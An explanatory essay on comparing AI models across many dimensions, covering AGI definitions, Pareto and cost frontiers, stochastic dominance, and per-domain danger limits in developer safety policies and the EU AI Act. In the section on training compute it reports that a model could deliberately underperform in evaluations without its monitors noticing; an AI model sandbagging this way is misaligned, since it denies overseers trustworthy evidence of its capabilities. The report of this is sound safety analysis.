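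Comparing Astra with people dimension by dimension narrows the disagreement. Marcus can accept that Astra is better than most people at research mathematics, and Brockman can accept that high scores in mathematics and games don't show whether it remembers a conversation from the previous day. They could then test its memory. A profile also has to describe a single system. OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, at about the same time as the AGI claims. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the discovery doesn't belong in Astra's profile.

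But a profile can't settle which abilities AGI requires. OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". A system with a poor memory might meet that definition by keeping good notes, but still fail the definition Marcus signed, which deliberately leaves out economic value. So Brockman and Marcus could agree on every score and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

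### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ from each other, but AI models may differ along other dimensions. Studies of AI benchmark scores disagree on how many factors explain the scores.

Memory is a good example of the difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the human division into working memory, long-term storage and retrieval, so memory accounts for 30 of their 100 points. Burnell and colleagues use a single memory faculty because they care about how well a system keeps track of information, and they think the mechanisms of human memory may not be relevant to AI.

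A model can make up for having no long-term storage by rereading a long record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That prediction may be right, and a test lasting several weeks could check it. If the model with the long record did as well as a person, a zero for memory in its profile would be hard to justify.

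Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search for the answers. They say the people compared with the system should at least have the same tools.

Some AI abilities have no human counterpart. Language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. This makes reading easier for the models in one way but contributes to their trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They expect AI to develop more abilities that don't fit their list. Morris and colleagues warn that a list based on human abilities can lead evaluators to overlook non-human skills.

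A list of practical skills would avoid some of these problems and be easier for employers to use, but it would be much longer. The US government's occupational database lists 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills, so an evaluator would have to choose among them with little theory to justify the choice.

The strongest argument for using human categories would be evidence that they predict what a system can do in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. There is some evidence of this kind for ADeLe's demand ratings, which have predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks.

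### Which people?

"Human level" can mean several things. *A Definition of AGI* defines the term by reference to well-educated adults, but a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything it tests, from calculus to musical judgement to remembering the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues say a college degree isn't enough, and many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100.

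Burnell and colleagues would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished upper secondary school, because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire through education. The sample would exclude a large part of the world's adults, and including them would probably raise an AI system's percentile on tasks that depend on schooling.

A percentile on each faculty can also understate how unusual a system is. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. But the half it beats at reasoning isn't the same half it beats at attention, and few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of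 0.5, one in 11 would be. A system that barely beat the median on every faculty would therefore be more consistently good than most of the sample.

The right comparison group depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI could help with a cyberattack needs a comparison with expert programmers. In the four-axis model described earlier, the best AI systems could score above one group of people and below another on the same axis.

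### Why profiles turn back into percentages

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would severely limit it. They recommend reporting the whole profile, but their abstract also gives the totals of 27% and 57%. Fourati's stricter re-scoring of the same ten domains likewise produced a single total.

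One reason to summarize a profile as a percentage is that whether a system is AGI is a yes-or-no question. A definition therefore needs a threshold, and a percentage shows how far a system is from it. But calculating the percentage requires the choices that a profile was supposed to avoid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that using an established theory limits evaluators' freedom to pick convenient domains, but notes that they still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight each domain and how to combine the results.

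These decisions can change the total considerably. GPT-5 scores 8 of the 30 points for the three kinds of memory and 49 of the other 70. If memory were a single domain, as in DeepMind's framework, and all eight domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score 65% instead of 57%. GPT-4 would rise only from 27% to 29%, so the progress between the two models would look larger.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same CHC theory and gives half of the total weight to sensorimotor ability:

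G = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with perfect scores in all the cognitive domains but no body would get 50%. Under *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills and touch, lacking a body would not lower the system's score.

DeepMind's framework has no overall total, but each of its ten scores combines several tasks, so a system that is excellent at deduction and poor at analogies could have an average score for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to combine the tasks, but mention simple aggregation and item response theory. Their requirement that a system beat the median on all ten faculties avoids having to weight the faculties, since extra knowledge cannot make up for a failure in attention.

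## Comparing models without weights: dominance and frontiers

Evaluators can also compare two AI models without weighting the dimensions. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If each model is better than the other on at least one dimension, they are incomparable.

Claude Opus 4.6 dominates Opus 4.5 on METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, because both of its horizons are longer. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are incomparable on Google's figures, since each beats the other on at least one test.

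Dominance uses only the order of two models on each dimension, so it doesn't require a common unit. It also can't produce a cycle, and adding a third model never changes how the first two compare. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a complete ranking, because it leaves two models unranked when each is better than the other on some dimension.

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. The three made-up models from earlier have these scores in coding and science: A (90, 60), B (70, 78) and C (74, 74). None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. A fourth model that scored 72 in coding and 70 in science would not be on the frontier, because C scores higher on both tests, although neither A nor B does.

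The word "frontier" has two other meanings in writing about AI. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. It may not be on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and cost, if a rival matches its accuracy for less money. A small, cheap model may be on that frontier without being a frontier model. The "jagged frontier" of the consultant experiment is the boundary between the tasks that one AI system can and can't do.

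### Why no weighted average puts C first

C is on the Pareto frontier but, as the weighted totals showed earlier, does not come first at any weight. This is because C lies just below the straight line from B to A on a graph with coding on the horizontal axis and science on the vertical axis. The line falls 18 points in science as it gains 20 in coding, or 0.9 points of science per point of coding. C's coding score of 74 is 4 points above B's, so the line's science score there is 78 − 0.9 × 4 = 74.4, compared with C's 74.

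The point on the line is a blend of 20% of A's scores and 80% of B's. It equals C in coding and beats C in science, so its weighted total is higher than C's whenever science has any weight. The blend's total is a weighted average of A's and B's totals, so at least one of them must score as high as the blend, and therefore higher than C. If science has no weight, A scores highest, with 90.

A buyer who can send coding requests to A and science requests to B doesn't need C, because A's 90 in coding and B's 78 in science are both better than C's scores. But C may be the best choice for a job that needs both skills at once, such as programming a simulation of a chemical reaction, where the weaker skill limits the result. A weighted average is the wrong rule for that job, and a buyer who looks at the whole frontier will at least consider C.

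### The price of refusing weights

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, describe incomparability as the price of using several measures. A short calculation shows how fast the price rises. Suppose a test has d dimensions, the models' results on them are unrelated, and there are no ties. The first of two random models is better on any one dimension with probability 1/2, so it is better on all d with probability (1/2)^d. The second model has the same chance, which gives:

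P(comparable) = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1 − d)

That is 1 in 2 for two dimensions and 1 in 512 for ten. Real benchmark scores tend to rise together, which makes dominance more common. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of dimensions has the same correlation. The correlation of 0.73 is the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

| Dimensions | Comparable pairs, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.73 |
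|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 76% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 38% |

So even with strongly correlated abilities, most pairs of models are incomparable on ten dimensions. The frontier also grows as dimensions are added. Among 100 models with unrelated scores, it contains on average about 5 models when there are two dimensions, 14 when there are three and 94 when there are ten, so with ten dimensions it does little to narrow a buyer's choice.

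These figures are probably too optimistic for a buyer choosing between current models. Epoch's correlation comes partly from comparing old models with new ones, and buyers don't need a frontier to prefer the new ones. Some dimensions are also negatively correlated. If better models tend to cost more, and the correlation between accuracy and cheapness is −0.5, one model dominates the other in only a third of pairs.

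It can also be easy to get onto a frontier. A model that is the sole leader on any one dimension is always on the frontier, however bad it is at everything else. Adding a dimension never removes a model unless there are ties, and a developer whose model isn't on the frontier can look for a dimension that would put it there.

### Accuracy against cost

Most published frontiers avoid this problem by using only two dimensions, usually accuracy and cost. In 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, used one to check whether elaborate coding agents were worth their price. They ran each system five times on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Here are some of the results, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets:

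| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

LDB and LATS are published agents. LDB debugs code that fails the example tests, and LATS explores alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues added the two simple methods, warming and escalation. Warming calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests, with more randomness in later attempts. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

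LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems, so warming dominates it. A leaderboard that listed only accuracy would have hidden the cost and made the clever search look responsible for the agent's success. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about finding good designs, because simply retrying can raise accuracy.

GPT-4 alone is a real example of model C. No system in the study was both cheaper and more accurate, so none dominates it. But sending each problem at random to either warming, with a probability of 76%, or escalation would cost $1.93 on average, the same as GPT-4 alone, and solve about 91.2% of the problems instead of 89.6%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier as a convex curve, which bulges outwards to include such mixtures, and leave GPT-4 off it. This is reasonable for cost and average accuracy,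 because a buyer can mix the systems, but it is less suitable for someone who needs the same behaviour every time.

The choice of cost measure matters too. The French company Mistral promoted its Mixtral 8x22B model with a graph of performance against active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each piece of text. Mixtral 8x7B has about as many active parameters as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that buyers compare actual prices. For researchers comparing model designs, they prefer a measure such as training compute, because prices change and large companies can charge less.

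Preparation costs can also affect a system's position. Kapoor and colleagues spent a few dollars searching for shorter prompts for a question-answering agent. With GPT-3.5, the shorter prompts cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after roughly 1,300 questions, so which system is cheapest depends on how many questions a buyer has.

### Later cost frontiers

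Much the same team later applied the method more widely in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, though this convex frontier leaves out undominated models like C.

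| Model | Benchmarks on which it was on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show how much a frontier depends on prices. When the researchers counted tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks instead of one. OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since its release, and a price cut can put a model on the frontier without changing what it can do.

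Two dimensions also leave out a lot. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web-agent benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. On a graph of accuracy and cost, those failures look the same. Replacing cost with time can also change which systems are on the frontier. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports four systems on its frontier of factual performance against cost, including DR Tulu and o4-mini-deep-research. The three systems it names on a frontier against time include neither of those, but they do include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not on the cost frontier.

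ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and draws a line through each model's results at different levels of reasoning. These lines usually flatten as the model reasons for longer. GPT-6 Astra's launch results are an exception. Under the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort had both the highest score and the lowest cost, so it dominated the other five. Of all twelve runs, only the Provider Adapter runs at high and maximum effort are undominated. Each point is a single run, so repeating them might change which runs are undominated.

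In an earlier comparison that included o3, ARC Prize found no single winner on ARC-AGI-1. It recommended o3 for the highest accuracy if cost and time didn't matter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost. A low score can also be valuable if the cost per task is low. In the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best entry solved 24% at $0.20 per task, a record for the private test set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

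### Falling prices and rising bills

Comparing frontiers over time shows how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the remaining models, they estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The data for coding were sparser but also showed falling prices.

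The same study finds that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times *more* expensive each year. The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the price of running the most capable models of the day rose because they are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost fixed, so roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending.

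The rate of 5 to 10 may overstate how fast prices fall for the average model. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than low prices, such as speed. The filter probably also contributes to the difference. It kept a later model only if it was cheaper or better than each earlier one, which builds some of the decline into the data.

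The frontier also shows who supplies each part of the market. In November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low- and mid-cost part of the GPQA-Diamond frontier, while closed models made up most of the part with the fewest errors. A ranking by score alone would have shown mainly that closed models were ahead.

### Drawing a frontier from noisy results

Measured scores are partly luck, and the models on a measured frontier tend to be the lucky ones. If 20 models were identical and their scores on two dimensions differed only because of random errors, an average of 3.6 of them would be on the measured frontier.

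One remedy is to require clear evidence before removing a model. The main text of *AI Agents That Matter* keeps an agent on the frontier unless another is *significantly* better on both dimensions, while its appendix compares only the averages. These rules can give different results. In the same experiment, a method that called GPT-4 up to five times without raising the randomness solved 92.0% for $2.51. Warming was slightly more accurate and slightly cheaper on average, so the appendix's rule removes the plain method. But the ranges for both accuracy and cost overlap, so the main text's rule would probably keep it. Both rules remove LATS, because even its best run (91.5%) was less accurate than warming's worst (92.1%).

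The strict rule keeps expensive systems on the frontier even when their lead in accuracy is tiny. LDB with GPT-4 beats warming by 0.1 percentage points, about one extra problem in every six runs, for 2.6 times the cost. If a buyer treated accuracy differences of less than one point as ties, warming would dominate LDB because it costs less. But the buyer has to choose that tolerance, which brings back some of the judgement that dominance was supposed to avoid.

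Repeating the test on the same problems measures only part of the uncertainty. With 164 problems, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone. The error in comparing two systems is often smaller, because both attempt the same problems.

### Using a range of weights

People who can't defend one exact set of weights may still agree on a range. One model then beats another if its weighted total is at least as high for every set of weights in the range, and higher for some. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes this with a benchmark that reports each model's results on d criteria and specifies a family of weights that users may apply to compare models.

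Suppose a buyer wants coding to count for between 30% and 45%, and science for the rest:

| Weight on coding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69.0 | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| 45% | 73.5 | 74.4 | 74.0 |

The order is B, C, A at both ends of the range, and it must be the same everywhere in between because each total changes in a straight line as the weight changes. The buyer gets a complete ranking without choosing an exact weight. A range from 40% to 60% would give no ranking, since each model beats each of the others somewhere in that range.

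When models are compared over a range of weights, a range containing only one set of weights gives a single score, the ordinary weighted average. If the range includes every possible set of weights, one model beats another only by dominating it. Narrowing the range makes more models comparable, but it requires scores in a common unit, and the result is only as good as the reasons for excluding the other weights.

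### Letting each model choose its weights

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) is a method from operations research, where analysts use it to compare organisations such as schools and bank branches. It gives each competitor the weights that suit it best, on the condition that no competitor gets more than 1 with the same weights. For C, the calculation is:

score of C = the largest possible 74u + 74v

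such that 90u + 60v ≤ 1 and 70u + 78v ≤ 1

Here u and v are the weights on coding and science, and neither can be negative. The weights most favourable to C are u = 0.9/141 and v = 1/141, which give A and B scores of exactly 1 and C about 0.997. These weights are in the same proportion as the 47.4% and 52.6% at which A and B tie. C would need about 74.2 on both tests to reach the line between A and B.

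The DEA score measures how close a model is to the frontier, which dominance alone doesn't. A model that scored 60 on both tests would get 0.81. A and B both get 1, so DEA doesn't rank one above the other. DEA can also overrate a model that is strong in only one area. A model with 91 in coding and 5 in science would get 1 with all the weight on coding. If coding had to count for between 20% and 80%, the model's score would fall to 0.88.

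With more dimensions, more models have a set of weights that favours them, so more of them score 1. The method also uses different weights for each model, so a score of 0.99 for one and 0.98 for another doesn't mean that a buyer should prefer the first.

### The GSD-front

Evaluators often have results from many sets of tasks, and a plain Pareto frontier can make poor use of them. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Here are two of theirs, renamed X and Y, with their accuracy and training speed on four data sets:

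| Data set | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, slow | 99%, slow |
| 2 | 85%, fast | 91%, fast |
| 3 | 91%, fast | 85%, fast |
| 4 | 96%, slow | 75%, slow |

Y does better on the first two data sets and X on the last two. Under the strict definition that Jansen and colleagues use, a classifier leaves the Pareto frontier only if one rival dominates it on every data set, so both stay. But if the data sets are a random sample of future work, only the overall collection of results matters. Both classifiers have one slow result of 75%, one fast result of 85% and one fast result of 91%. Their remaining results are both slow, but X's is 96% and Y's is 99%, so Y is the better choice.

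Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) extends this reasoning. Y dominates X if:

average of u(Y's results) ≥ average of u(X's results), for every permitted u

Each u assigns a value to a result. It is permitted if it gives a higher value to results that are better on some measures and no worse on the others. For a measure whose differences are meaningful, such as accuracy, it must also give equal value to equal gains at the same speed. For a measure that only ranks results, such as slow, medium and fast, the steps can be any size. The GSD-front contains every model that no other model strictly dominates in this sense. Jansen and colleagues prove that it never contains a model that the Pareto frontier excludes, and it is often smaller.

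*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) used the same kind of dominance to compare classifiers on 16 data sets. In the 2024 study, Jansen and colleagues compared seven well-known types of classifier on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and running time. All seven were on the Pareto frontier, but only random forests, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were on the GSD-front. Decision trees dominated the four that were not on it.

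The researchers also developed a statistical test of whether a classifier belongs on the front for the wider population of data sets, not just the sample. Support vector machines, one of the four classifiers that decision trees had beaten, passed this test against four of their six rivals. The result would have held even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets had come from an unrelated source. In a second experiment, with 62 data sets, the test did not show that a new classifier belonged on the front alongside five established ones. Researchers can therefore use the test to challenge a claim that a new method adds something.

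The GSD-front avoids weights on the measures, but it still weights the data sets. It excludes X, even though X is the better choice for someone whose work resembles data sets 3 and 4. The experiments used conventional classifiers, so they don't show how much the method would shorten a list of today's leading language models.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) later applied this method to text from a language model. For each of 50 article openings, the study compared the human continuation with five by a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of the five used a different method of choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. The three measures were an automatic score and ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the researchers, who did not know the source of each text. The human text was on the GSD-front, so none of the five methods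 dominated it on these measures.

That finding would no longer be statistically significant if just two of the 50 prompts came from another source. The automatic score was also a harmonic mean of coherence, variety and predictability, so the comparison still depended on a formula for trading those qualities against each other. Garces Arias and colleagues found that 88.0% of papers on text generation in 2024 reported several measures one by one, and only 7.6% used a method that compares systems on all of them together.

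## Limits set dimension by dimension in safety rules and law

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or no about that model, as does a regulator deciding whether to impose extra duties on its developer. Neither needs to rank the model against others, so they can decide even though dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. The relevant part of the model's profile depends on the question.

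Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 for cyberattack, 60 for biology, 70 for long documents, 60 for planning and 20 for memory. Suppose also that its developer must add safeguards if the model scores 80 or more on a dangerous ability (here cyberattack or biology), and may call the model generally competent only if it scores at least 50 on everything.

| Rule | Value | Danger limit of 80 | Competence limit of 50 |
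|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 90 | reached | met |
| Average | 60 | not reached | met |
| Lowest | 20 | not reached | not met |

The highest value is the right measure of danger, because a poor memory doesn't cancel out a dangerous skill. The lowest is the right measure of competence, and the average is wrong for both. All three are cases of the power mean described earlier, which approaches the highest value as p goes to infinity.

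In practice each dimension can have its own limit:

- Danger: xᵢ ≥ dᵢ for at least one dangerous dimension i
- Competence: xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every dimension i

Here xᵢ is the model's value on dimension i, and dᵢ and cᵢ are the limits. These rules need no weights or common unit, so an evaluator can use the number of working exploits for one limit and a percentage for another. But the chance of at least one measurement error grows with the number of tests. If a model is safely below ten limits and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A competent model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of ten tests would miss the competence standard just as often.

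### Three levels for one model

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets separate High and Critical limits in each domain it tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out this level. It confirmed the level in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before launch.

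Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This score was not decisive, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

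OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break into both, without suggesting how. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

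The outside testing firm Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also weak evidence for "many" systems. The two sets of tests may have been run under different conditions, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at its highest level of effort. OpenAI regards test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and on that view the stricter level is a reasonable choice, since missing a danger could do far more harm than the delay and inconvenience of a false alarm.

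For biology, OpenAI compared Astra with limits based on the performance of human experts:

| Test | Limit | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

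Astra exceeds three of the four limits, but it exceeds the one for hands-on knowledge only if refusals count as successes. Counting them that way suits a danger limit, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, but it would be wrong for a claim of competence, because a refusal doesn't help the user. Evaluators should therefore consider a limit's purpose when scoring the test as well as when combining the results. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, and thinks two of the tests may be too easy to be informative about newer models.

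Astra did not reach any of the four limits for Critical in biology, which concern abilities such as designing new pathogens. On a test of predicting how well altered viruses would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600. OpenAI describes the limits on the other three tests as difficult to set. They rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a near miss on one of them would mean little, but Astra's results on those tests weren't close.

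One test of AI self-improvement used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, still below OpenAI's limit for the High level.

### Nearly equal totals, different safeguards

Anthropic also sets separate limits. A model reaches the CB-1 limit if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had placed there as a precaution.

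Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, mainly because experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on the abstracts of papers, and made scientific mistakes that people outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic assessed AI research separately. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Anthropic also had not seen AI cause a lasting doubling in the pace of its progress.

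Anthropic also has an index that combines many tests into one number. Opus 5.5 scores 169.12 on it and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, scores 167.93. A limit on the index would treat the two alike unless it fell within that 1.2-point gap. Yet Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is far less capable of helping to develop new weapons. It therefore applies a broader restriction to Opus 5.5, but not to Sonnet 5.5, on help with biology research that has both harmful and beneficial uses.

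Separate limits also let a developer adjust the safeguards in one domain without changing the rest of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the public form, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

For weaker models, Anthropic partly relies on a ranking. It reasons that Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can't have reached the higher limits, because Opus 5.5 hasn't and they are less capable. This would follow if Opus 5.5 were better at every relevant ability, but Anthropic claims only that the other two are less capable on most of its tests. The difference matters because a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular task. Haiku 5.5, for example, did better than both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of a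 biology test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic was not alarmed, because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did badly on long research tasks. That judgement seems fair, though Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku in this area, without human experts.

### A public body's results by domain

Developers have an interest in where their own models fall, so results from a public body are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests leading models, published results by domain in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025:

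| Domain | Earlier result | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, apprentice-level tasks | just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% |
| Chemistry and biology, open-ended questions | level with PhD-level experts in 2024 | up to 60% better than the experts |
| Tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% success in 2023 | 60% |

Models were ahead of experts in one domain but still failed half of the beginners' tasks in another. An average over the three domains would have given a biosecurity official and a cybersecurity official the same figure, although only one of them was dealing with models that had already passed the experts. The table doesn't show which domain improved fastest, because the tests have no common unit and the periods differ. The figures also no longer describe the best models, especially in cybersecurity. The institute's approach is still useful for later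 models, since each official can follow the trend in their own domain.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is:

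training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that scored slightly higher than Llama in the ADeLe study is far below the limit. Its base model, from Alibaba, was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek's further training added little.

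The comparison illustrates several things that the compute figure misses. DeepSeek trained the small model on the output of a much larger one, whose training the estimate doesn't include. Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. The small model reasons at length before it answers, and the figure doesn't include that computation either. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness likewise varied widely with reasoning effort, with no change in its training. A training total also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous in biology, in cybersecurity or in no particular area.

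Supporters of the limit value it because it is available early and hard to dispute. A developer can calculate the figure from its plans, before the model exists, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the limit. The calculation doesn't depend on a harness, a judge or a choice of questions. A model also can't lower the figure by performing badly on purpose, as it could with a test score. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed the model to evade them.

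Regulators can ask developers for their records of training compute, but researchers and journalists mostly have to guess. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public records of 62 models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample.

The Act doesn't rely on compute alone. Its Annex XIII lists criteria that the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk:

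| Aspect | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Resources | number of parameters; quality or size of the data; training compute |
| Abilities | kinds of input and output; results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools |
| Reach | impact on the EU market, which regulators presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users; number of registered end-users |

The Commission can use these criteria to designate a model below the compute limit, and a developer above the limit can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The criteria include reach, which neither compute nor any test of ability measures. Reach matters because a mediocre model with many millions of users may do more damage than a better one with a thousand. But Annex XIII gives no weights and, apart from the number of business users, no limits. A developer can tell in advance whether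 it will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but it can only guess how officials will weigh the criteria. Compute is therefore more useful for flagging models early than for making the slower final decision, for which the criteria are better suited.

### Harms that need several abilities

Separate limits can miss a model that has several moderate abilities and no outstanding one. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model must succeed at all of them:

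| Model | Chance of success at each step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41% |
| Q | 99%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 3% |

A limit of 95% on each ability would catch Q and miss P, although P completes the attack about 15 times as often. Morris and colleagues similarly think that real catastrophes rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes both reasoning and knowledge of the field. They suggest that evaluators track the general level of a model's weaker abilities as well as its peaks. They expect a rise in that level to make dangerous peaks more likely, but they haven't tested this.

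A better remedy is to set the limit on the whole harmful task. OpenAI's second condition for Critical does this by requiring a complete attack, and some of Irregular's tests also require one. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-step attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points above Sol's. On Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, 100% for simulated network attacks and 52% for evading detection. The highest of these scores would overstate how often Astra could complete an attack that had to stay hidden.

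So the highest-value rule is right across different harms, but within each harm the weakest necessary ability matters most:

danger = highest, over all harms, of (lowest ability that the harm requires)

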